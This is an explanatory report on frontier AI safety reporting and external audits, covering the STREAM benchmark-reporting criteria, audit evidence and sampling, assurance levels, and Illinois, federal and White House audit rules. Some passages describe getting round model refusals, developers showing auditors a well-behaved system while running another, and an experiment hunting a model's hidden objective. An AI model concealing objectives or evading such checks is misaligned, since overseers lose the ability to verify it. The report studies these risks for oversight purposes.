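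Other reviews have found that safety is among the weaker parts of published documentation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that over 90% of 100 model cards covered technical categories, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. Safety sections, where they exist, may offer little to check. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a model poses low risk to critical infrastructure. Readers need the evaluation's scope and method, the raters' qualifications and the scoring criteria to assess that claim, but typically the method is vague and all the testers work for the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists scarce public information as one reason outsiders have done little to assess whether developers follow their safety frameworks.

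### STREAM, applied to one test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist of 28 criteria for describing safety tests in model reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it with feedback from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. A report gets one point for fully satisfying a criterion and half a point for meeting a stated minimum. The first version applies only to chemical and biological weapons benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

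SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, designed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure whether a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all used versions of it in 2025.

A report must first explain what the test measures and which threat it concerns. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Such people might fail for lack of laboratory skills, so a model that can troubleshoot experiments like an expert could help them substantially. The report must also include a sample question, with any dangerous details removed, so that readers can judge how relevant and difficult the test is.

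Results also depend on the number of questions, the answer format and the grading. The format can change how two models compare. OpenAI's report on o3 used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, but the easier format may have been unable to show the improvement.

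The report must describe how hard the testers tried to get good answers from the model, which researchers call elicitation. This includes the tools and prompts they gave the model, how many attempts they allowed it and whether they switched off its safeguards. A model that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal. In an invented example by McCaslin and colleagues, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and reaches 63.7% with additional software support, more computation and the best of five attempts. The report should also say how many times the testers ran the test and how uncertain the scores are.

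A human baseline helps readers interpret a model's test score. The report should state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how much time and help they got, and what incentive they had to do well. If the experts were rushed or bored, their scores will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison.

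The developer should also state which scores would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous capability, and whether it chose them before testing. Another invented example sets the line at 60%, the average score of human novices. A lower score counts as strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skills, and a higher one calls for more tests. The model that scored 47.3% or 63.7% would fall below or above that line depending on how hard the testers tried. A developer that had not committed itself beforehand could pick whichever threshold or testing conditions gave the more convenient answer.

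Finally, the report must connect the results to a conclusion about risk. It should explain which tests mattered most, what results would have changed that conclusion, and how long the safety team had to consider the actual results before release. It should also mention serious disagreements and how much the model might improve in the next few months as people find better ways to use it.

Developers can leave out details that would help attackers or reveal proprietary methods. They still get credit under STREAM if they show those details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party vouches for them in the report. A developer can also earn full marks for honestly describing a bad test, so a high score doesn't mean that the test is good or the model is safe.

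### How three model reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers graded most of the tests independently, all three discussed the results, and they invited the companies to object.

The 28 criteria count as 23 because several are alternatives to each other. Between them, the reports at least partly satisfied 16 of the 23 for at least one test, but no company came close to 16 on any single test. OpenAI's best-described test at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's 5 of 19. Companies could therefore improve their reports a good deal just by adopting each other's practices.

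None of the reports satisfied the other seven criteria. Among other things, they did not include sample questions, describe elicitation in full, or specify which results would have overturned their conclusions. Anthropic, for example, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but published none of them, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall simple facts or plan a difficult procedure.

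Google DeepMind's report shows how much an omission can matter. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people, so readers could see only that the new model was somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of the test.

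The study is small, and the graders had helped to write the standard. They also chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so many others were probably worse. But all three reports came out before STREAM, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. The grades describe reporting in spring 2025 and may be too low for the companies' current reports.

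STREAM's first version also excludes trials that measure how much a model helps people with a task. Amazon relied partly on such a trial in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026). An outside firm, Nemesys Insights, ran the trial with nearly 800 participants and concluded that the model was below Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the firm also found that the model meaningfully improved plans for radiological attacks, and Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring in response. This account is more informative than a statement that the model passed. To compare the result with another company's, a reader would need to know the size of the improvement and the size that would have crossed the threshold.

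### What would make two reports comparable

Two companies could both get full marks on STREAM and still be impossible to compare, because the standard does not require them to use the same tests or thresholds. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes common threshold criteria to address this problem. Combining that idea with the most important parts of STREAM suggests that, for each severe risk, both reports should contain at least:

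- the same threat, including the attacker's skills and resources and the help the attacker would need from the model;
- results from at least one shared test, with the same questions, answer format and grading;
- the version of the model that the company tested, whether its safeguards were on, and how it differs from the released version;
- the tools, number of attempts and computation that the testers allowed, with at least one result under settings that both companies use;
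- average and best scores, with the number of runs and the margin of error;
- human scores on the same version of the test, with the participants' qualifications, time and resources;
- the results that would have changed the company's conclusion, and whether it chose them before testing;
- the conclusion itself, the other evidence for it, and a statement from an independent party about anything the company withheld.

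Most of this would take little extra work for a company that already tests its models carefully. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. The shared test would be harder to arrange, because companies would have to agree on one and replace it when models became too good for it, as may already have happened with the easier version of the virology test. Companies could still run their own tests, which might suit their models better, but readers could not use those to rank the companies.

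## How does an external audit work, and what is a clean result worth?

Even the most detailed model report is the developer's own account, but an external auditor can check it against non-public records. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The value of such an audit to the public depends on what the auditor examines and how likely the auditor is to notice a breach.

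For example, a developer might promise in its safety framework not to ship any model until a safety committee has reviewed the model's biological-risk tests. The auditor would then have to find out whether the developer kept this promise over the past year.

### Scope and criteria

The auditor and the developer start with a contract that defines what the audit covers. For the committee promise, the hard part is listing the models. Brundage and colleagues note that developers keep many versions, including previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor who looks only at the flagship model may correctly find that the committee reviewed it in time, but never learn that a partner received a different model without any review. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which a conclusion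 that is right about one part of the company is wrong about the whole.

They therefore want auditors to be free to widen the scope as they learn more. Outside researchers did not have that freedom when they investigated the Hugging Face hack at OpenAI's offices in the summer of 2026. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the three researchers had six days and could pursue only seven questions, which the parties had agreed on beforehand.

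The auditor also needs criteria, and the promise is vaguer than it looks. "Ships" may or may not include use by the developer's own staff. "Reviewed" could mean a two-hour meeting or an email that the chair skimmed. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, describe several ways to handle this. A reviewer can simply grade the promise as written, which is cheap but leaves a lot to interpretation. It can also grade how mature the company's process is on a five-step scale, although Homewood and colleagues think this goes beyond what a compliance review needs. The middle course is to translate the promise into controls, which are specific arrangements that either exist or do not. For the committee promise, they might be:

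- The developer keeps a list of every model version that anyone outside the company can use, with the date of first access.
- Staff finish the biological tests, on the version they intend to release, before the committee meets.
- Committee members receive the full results at least two working days before the meeting.
- The release system blocks a model until the committee's chair has signed off.

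Some promises cannot become controls because no conduct would break them. Homewood and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's 2025 framework, which says the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. They suggest naming the conditions that would trigger the consultation. Until a company does so, nobody can determine whether it has complied with such a clause.

Brundage and colleagues add that auditors can register their questions, measures and criteria before they see any results. Otherwise, once the auditor found that the partner had an early copy, the developer could argue that a preview doesn't count as a release.

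### The evidence for one promise

Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's sources into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements by managers, describe how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, document how it carries out its policies. Operational sources, such as staff interviews and walkthroughs, show what people do from day to day. Technical sources include test results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests. The later tiers support firmer findings, but leaking them would generally do more damage.

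The main evidence for the committee promise is a sequence of five times: when staff finished the tests, when the committee received the results, when it met, when it signed off, and when someone outside the company first used the model. If the times are in that order for every model and the committee saw the right results, the developer kept its promise.

| Evidence | What would support the promise | What would count against it |
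|---|---|---|
| Test files | Results for the released version, complete before the meeting | Results for an earlier version, or results that staff finished after the meeting |
| Committee minutes | A date before the release and a discussion of the results | No mention of the biological tests, or an edit history that starts after the release |
| Approval emails and tickets | A sign-off before deployment | A sign-off after deployment, or by someone without authority |
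| Deployment logs | First outside access after the sign-off | Access for a partner or customer before the sign-off |
| Separate interviews with members | Matching accounts of what the results were and what members asked | A member who never saw the results or learned of the release from the news |
| Repeated tests | Scores close to those the committee saw | Much higher scores, which suggest that the committee relied on poor evidence |

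An auditor should prefer timestamps that a computer recorded automatically, because anyone can write minutes after the event. The auditor should also compare sources, because a forger would have to change the minutes, the calendar, the approval ticket and the deployment log consistently, and could still be caught if a committee member remembered events differently.

Interviews can reveal what documents omit, but employees may withhold information. Homewood and colleagues list several reasons, including fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements and the money employees stand to make from a successful release. Private interviews and anonymous surveys reduce the problem.

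Repeating the tests shows whether the committee reviewed accurate results, which the auditor can't learn from checking the dates. If the auditor's scores are much worse than the committee's, the committee did meet, but it reviewed misleading results. Whether that breaks the promise depends on the criteria. It would matter in an adequacy assessment, which would also cover whether the tests themselves were any good.

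### How much access the auditor needs

An auditor can read the minutes and logs without access to the model, but repeating the tests requires it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for outside testers. At AL1, testers can only send the model queries and read its output (black-box access), and they receive minimal information about the model. At AL2, they also get a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words (grey-box access), and they receive substantial information. At AL3, they can examine everything and retrain the model (white-box access), and they receive comprehensive information.

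Deeper access makes testers less likely to overlook a dangerous ability. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in capability and AL3 for a step change. Time also matters. Some evaluators get more than 20 working days, but the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

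Goyal and colleagues simulated audits to measure how much access to a model helps an auditor. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far each network could see into the audited model, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. More queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access when the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. But access was decisive when the auditor had to detect that a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different question. To detect lies by large language models, the auditor needed to see one layer of the model's internal activity, and seeing more layers helped little.

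The swapped answers are closest to the committee example, because a developer could give the auditor a safer version of the model than the one it released. Goyal and colleagues used small models they had trained themselves for the first two tasks, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for frontier models. They also did not vary access to documents and logs, which matter most for a promise about procedure.

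Auditors can get both kinds of access through an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators usually work at the developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators see whatever staff doing similar risk assessments can see, and that the developer give its reasons whenever it refuses a request. If a company refuses without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. A developer that withheld its deployment log without good reason could then not get a clean result just because its meeting minutes were in order.

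### How many decisions to check

Auditors often lack the time to examine every decision, so they check a random sample. If a share p of decisions break the rule, the chance that n random checks all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. When 5% of decisions break the rule, ten checks will all come back clean about 60% of the time (0.95^10), so ten clean checks are weak evidence that the violation rate is below 5%. With 59 checks, the chance falls to 4.8%. An auditor therefore needs 59 clean checks to rule out a violation rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, and 299 to rule out a rate of 1% or more.

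This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every violation it examines. If it recognises only 80% of them, it needs 74 clean checks instead of 59. If it recognises 20%, it needs 299. If the developer forges records so well that no check would detect the forgery, no number of checks is enough.

The sample must also be random. The formula doesn't apply if the developer picks the cases, or if the violations are concentrated in a few rushed weeks that the auditor doesn't examine.

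Sampling works well for decisions that a company makes thousands of times a year, such as how staff handle alerts from a monitoring system, but badly for model releases, of which a developer may have only a handful. The formula above treats the pool of decisions as practically endless. For a small pool, a standard from ASTM (2023) uses the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for the pool shrinking with every check. If D of N decisions break the rule, the chance that a sample of n misses them all is the number of ways to choose n decisions from the N − D good ones, divided by the number of ways to choose n from all N.

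Suppose the developer released eight models and skipped the committee once. An auditor who checks n releases at random has a 1 − n/8 chance of missing that violation, which is 50% for four releases and 12.5% for seven. With fewer than 20 releases, leaving out even one gives a single violation more than a 5% chance of being missed. The auditor must therefore check every release, after first confirming that the list of releases is complete, for example by comparing it with deployment logs and customer contracts.

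### From draft findings to follow-up

Before the auditor reaches a conclusion, the developer should get a chance to correct factual errors. Suppose the auditor writes in a draft that the committee met the day after a release. The developer replies that this was a second meeting and produces minutes of an earlier one. The auditor should check when those minutes were written and ask the members about the meeting before changing the finding. If the developer merely dislikes the finding, it should stand. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document the company's objections, so readers can see how the auditor dealt with them, and to send unresolved disputes to arbitration.

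The auditor must then decide whether any departure from the rules is a material deviation, meaning one large enough to matter to someone relying on the audit. A deviation is probably not material if the committee met in time but its secretary filed the minutes three days late, but it is material if a partner could use a model for two weeks before the committee saw the tests.

Brundage and colleagues say an audit report should give the scope, the reasons for any exclusions, the assurance level, the conclusions with the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. The board and the relevant executives should get the full text, and the public should get at least a standardised summary. If the company writes the summary, the auditor should attest that it is fair. For the committee promise, a useful summary might read: "We checked all eight releases against deployment logs. The committee reviewed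 seven in time. One partner preview went out eleven days before the review."

To stop companies from using redactions to hide bad news, Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators in embedded assessments keep editorial control. The developer would have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, such as the content of the biological tests, and the evaluator would tell readers whether the redactions were material to the conclusions. In the investigation of the Hugging Face hack, by contrast, OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

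Charnock and colleagues want a senior employee to be formally responsible for the developer's response after publication, and they want the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt and how. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body. In the committee example, the developer cannot undo the early release, but it can change its release system to block any model without a sign-off. The auditor could return and test the change by trying to release a dummy model without one.

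Brundage and colleagues expect that companies will often fix problems before the results come out. This is good for safety, but a final report that mentions only the repaired system would look the same as a report on a company that never broke its promise. The summary should therefore include violations that the developer has since fixed.

An audit's conclusions also go out of date. A finding about last year's releases is weak evidence about a new model that reaches customers by another route. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and to lapse when those conditions change materially.

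### Minimal and fuller compliance reviews

An "independent compliance review" could mean very different things at different companies. Homewood and colleagues describe three versions, which companies can mix. All three involve one of the "Big Four" accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte), because these firms know how to run compliance reviews and protect sensitive information, though they have little expertise in frontier AI.

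| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI evaluation firm | Accounting firm and experts in several fields |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, with staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Criteria | The framework as written | A few controls for key commitments | Detailed controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
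| Response to violations | No delays | The company delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | The same, with more key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

In the committee example, a minimalist reviewer could confirm that the committee exists, read the board's minutes and collect a signed statement that the committee reviewed every model. The reviewer would not see the approval emails or deployment logs, so they would probably miss a late review unless someone had mentioned it to the board. A more ambitious reviewer could read the emails and question the committee's members. They would probably catch a late review of a public release, because the release date is public. They would catch a late review of a private preview only if someone mentioned it, because they would not see the system logs. Homewood and colleagues count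 those logs as technical evidence, which only the comprehensive review includes.

Homewood and colleagues think that leading companies could manage either of the first two versions in their first review. The minimalist version may be useful practice for the company, but it is of almost no use to outsiders, because the company decides when to hold the review and whether to disclose the result, and can carry on as before if the reviewer finds a violation.

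### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade confidence in an audit's conclusions, whereas the access levels AL1 to AL3 describe only what a tester can see. A high AAL doesn't mean a company is safe, since an auditor can be very confident that its safeguards are poor.

| | Time and access | Reliance on the company's statements | What the auditor could still miss |
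|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of a system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Heavy; the auditor takes most statements at face value | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; grey-box access, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Moderate; conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
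| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Low; the auditor verifies every material claim | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, inspection of hardware, unannounced visits, several independent teams | Minimal; the methods assume that the company may be trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

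At AAL-1, the auditor of the committee promise would read the minutes it received and interview a few people. The auditor would notice if the company had no minutes, but not if someone had written them afterwards. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call such an engagement an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor would inspect release checklists and decision records, and repeat some of the biological tests. One of their sample conclusions for this level, that the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", fits the committee example almost exactly. At AAL-3, the auditor would follow release decisions as the company made them.

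AAL-4 applies when the auditor must assume that a well-resourced company is trying to deceive it. In an interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines cut emissions when they detected a test. An AI developer could similarly show auditors a well-behaved system and run another one elsewhere. To rule this out, auditors would have to account for the company's computing hardware and what it was running. Brundage and colleagues think such checks could one day verify an agreement between the United States and China.

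They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 already feasible and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought large investments might make AAL-3 feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain. They roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. An AAL-2 audit would thus cost about 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue at which California considers a frontier developer large.

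Audits have moved towards AAL-2 but have not clearly reached it. The two embedded assessments that Charnock and colleagues describe, at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave evaluators unusual access, but one lasted three weeks and the other six days, while AAL-2 takes months. Other researchers already treat AAL-2 as a benchmark. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that outsiders check whether a company's staff still understand the research that AI does for them, and names AAL-2 as sufficient for this. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI, the nonprofit he founded to promote such audits, plans pilot projects but does not aim to become an auditor itself.

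### What a clean report is worth

A clean report should make a violation seem less likely, but how much less depends on how often the auditor would have caught one. Suppose 1,000 developers made the committee promise and 300 broke it, and an auditor catches 80% of violations and never raises a false alarm. The auditor exposes 240 violators and gives the other 60 a clean report. The 700 developers that kept their promise also get clean reports. Of the 760 clean reports, 60 are wrong, so a developer with a clean report still has about an 8% chance of having broken its promise.

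If the auditor catches only 20% of violations, violators receive 240 of the 940 clean reports, or about 26%. A reader who started with an estimate of 30% has learned very little, although the words "no violations found" are the same in both reports.

In general, if the prior probability of a violation is v and the auditor catches a share s of violations, the probability that remains after a clean report is v(1 − s) / (v(1 − s) + 1 − v). The result depends heavily on how much the reader trusted the company beforehand:

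| Probability of a violation before the audit | After a clean report, if the auditor catches 80% | After a clean report, if the auditor catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 8% |
| 30% | 8% | 26% |
| 60% | 23% | 55% |

s depends on everything that can go wrong earlier in the audit. The auditor who checked four of eight releases has at best a 50% chance of catching a single violation. At 50%, a clean report lowers the probability of a violation from 30% to 18%. If the only trace of an early preview is in a deployment log that the auditor never sees, s is close to zero for that violation, and a clean report is almost no evidence that it didn't happen.

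False alarms would mainly make adverse findings less reliable. If each auditor wrongly accuses 10% of the developers that kept their promise, a clean report from the better auditor still leaves about a 9% chance that the developer broke its promise. But an accusation from that auditor is right only 77% of the time, and one from the weaker auditor only 46% of the time. The risk of false accusations is a good reason to let companies correct factual errors.

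A company could also hire two auditors and publish only the better result. If each catches 80% of violations independently of the other, a violator has a 36% chance of getting at least one clean report. A reader who sees that report should put the probability of a violation at 13%, rather than the 8% that applies when there is only one audit. Readers therefore need to know about every audit the company commissioned. They also need to know whether an auditor that depends on the client's fees would have reported what it found.

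Nobody knows the real value of s for audits of AI developers, and Brundage and colleagues do not attach detection rates to their levels. They suggest having a second auditor with the same access repeat an audit, which would measure reliability. But two auditors can agree because both missed the same thing. A better test is to plant a violation and see whether auditors find it. Goyal and colleagues cite such an experiment, in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. A team with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not.

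## What will the required audits check?

The value of a clean report depends partly on what the auditor had to check. Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier developers to undergo audits. A bill in Congress would require them nationally and add a more demanding assessment for the largest companies. Six companies have also promised the White House they will hire auditors. Developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice must generally use outside evaluators.

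| | Legal force | What the outsider checks | How often | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from January 1, 2028 | Compliance with one section of the act, which includes following the developer's own framework | Yearly | The public, with redactions |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Federal bill | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Yearly | The public, with redactions |
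| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Federal bill | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | At least every six months | The Commerce Department in full; the public with redactions |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Whether the company's internal controls work | No interval announced | A committee of the company's board |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code for meeting a binding law | What a model can do and how well its safeguards hold | Generally for each new model | The EU's AI Office |

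### The Illinois audit

Law firms' summaries of SB 315 differ on what the auditor must examine. The act, as the Illinois General Assembly passed it, requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. The auditor must therefore check that the developer followed its own framework, reviewed it at least once a year, justified any material changes to it, published its model reports, sent the state its summaries of internal risks, explained its redactions and made no materially false or misleading statements.

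The ban on false statements could extend the audit well beyond a check of procedures. If a model report describes a risk as low, the auditor has to examine the evidence to judge whether that statement was materially false or misleading. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith limits this scrutiny, because a company can be wrong about a risk without breaking the law.

The audit does not cover the duty to report serious incidents to the state (Section 15) or the protections for whistleblowers (Section 20). An auditor could therefore find full compliance with Section 10 at a company that had hidden an incident from the state. Because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, a careful auditor might still come across the hidden incident, but the act does not require the auditor to look for it.

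The audit also covers only what the developer's framework covers. The law does not require a framework for models below the training threshold, but if a developer chose to include them, the auditor would have to check those promises too.

The first audit reports may well not appear until late 2028 or 2029. Developers must have a framework and retain an auditor starting on January 1, 2028, so the auditor will have no record of compliance to examine on that day. The act requires developers to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

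Auditors must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but they do not need a licence. An accounting firm that hires a few specialists could qualify. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, where the phrase comes from, it refers to a detailed body of rules. Frontier AI has nothing comparable yet, so auditors will be largely free to choose their methods. The act also restricts financial ties between auditor and client.

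Developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they have published. They may insist that the auditor read documents on their premises and take no notes. The act does not mention interviews with staff or access to the models themselves. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but a reluctant company could argue that "materials" means documents. The act sets no assurance level, so an audit consisting of a few weeks of reading could satisfy it, as could one that spent a year checking logs.

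### "Substantially complied"

The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10. The auditor must also describe and explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The act defines neither "substantially" nor "material".

Suppose again that a developer promised a committee review before every release and skipped it for one of eight. One auditor might conclude that the developer substantially complied, and list the missed review as a material deviation. Another might think that one unreviewed model defeats the purpose of the promise, and refuse to find substantial compliance. Both readings fit the act. Someone comparing companies should therefore read the list of deviations before the overall verdict.

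The report must also contain a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, which are meant to ensure that the company follows its own rules. This includes whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out. If a company kept all its promises this year because one conscientious manager reminded everybody, this part of the report should reveal that weakness. But good controls only make a company more likely to follow its rules, whether or not those rules are good.

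Finally, the report must state the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. A reader can use this to judge how likely the auditor was to catch a violation.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings. The developer writes the summary, and the act does not require the auditor to confirm that it is fair. Readers can compare the summary with the redacted report if the redactions leave enough of the text. The state emergency management agency and the attorney general are entitled only to the redacted version, but if they obtain an unredacted copy, the act exempts it from public records requests.

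A developer that does not get audited faces the same maximum penalties as one that breaks its own framework. A bad audit report gives the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit but does not itself trigger a fine. The act does not penalize auditors for poor work.

### The federal bill's two tiers

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated July 22. Congress has not passed the bill. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported at the end of September that President Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse.

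The bill's lower tier covers "large" frontier developers, defined as those that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. The Illinois threshold is based only on revenue and is set at $500 million in a single year. A start-up that has spent $2 billion and earned $60 million would therefore be subject to the federal audit but not the Illinois one. A company with no revenue would be exempt from both.

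These developers would need a yearly compliance audit. Much of the wording, including "substantially complied", matches the Illinois act, with two important differences. The federal audit would cover only compliance with the developer's own framework, so the auditor would not have to check whether the company's public statements are true. But the auditor would have a right to timely access to "records, personnel, systems" as well as documents, which would make it much harder for a company to refuse interviews.

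The penalties are also far larger. The maximum is $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a separate violation. A company that went a year without the required audit could owe $365 million, compared with $1 million for a first offence in Illinois.

The upper tier covers "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over the same 36 months. They would have to meet the lower tier's requirements and also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models that only its own staff use.

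To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan with the tests and methods it intends to use and how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create, would grant the licences. The assessments would start a year after the first licensed IVO can take on a client, so the duty would never begin if no organisation qualified.

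The reporting lines are meant to stop the developer from filtering bad news:

1. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the recommendations.
3. The IVO has seven days to give its opinion on whether that response is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary the IVO's opinion and a summary of the findings, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

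If officials think the redactions go too far, the Under Secretary can review them against the original. The Illinois act has no such procedure. The IVO would also have to send a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for example because a model turned out to have unexpected abilities.

A finding of inadequacy would not automatically stop a model's development, release or use. The penalties in this part of the bill are for refusing access, failing to respond, withholding reports and similar failures. The Under Secretary would have to specify when corrective action is mandatory, so the consequences of a bad assessment would depend on regulations that have not yet been written. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development,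 release or internal use.

In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step forward but objects that oversight begins too late unless companies record their decisions as they make them. The objection has some force. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but this is of little help if nobody recorded why the company released a model. The Under Secretary could fill this gap by including record-keeping in the minimum requirements for frameworks.

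A less obvious weakness of the bill is that the Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. That makes sense if training runs keep growing. But if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, the audits would cover fewer and fewer of those models, and only Congress could lower the threshold.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that companies should have: internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external "auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee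 that receives the reports.

The accord is a promise and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding." *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he also said the companies understand they have to police themselves. A government task force oversees the accord but has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The accord does state that it may make sense to turn its four steps into law over time.

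The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to the ones Stan lists after a meeting with the task force on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting.

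Oddly, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor will apply. This may not matter much in practice, since the auditor can begin by learning how the company works. It could even help if the auditor points out gaps in the draft standards, though an auditor who helps write the standards will later be judging its own work. But because of this order, the number of companies with an auditor on January 1 will not show what the auditors are checking.

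The wording is also vague about what the auditor must do. The accord asks for an assessment of whether controls work. In the White House's later statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor is to "monitor model safety". Assessing controls requires access to the company's procedures and records, while a testing firm with access to the model could claim to be monitoring its safety. Because the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", a company could probably satisfy it with a short evaluation, like METR's of Claude Opus 5.5, instead of an audit.

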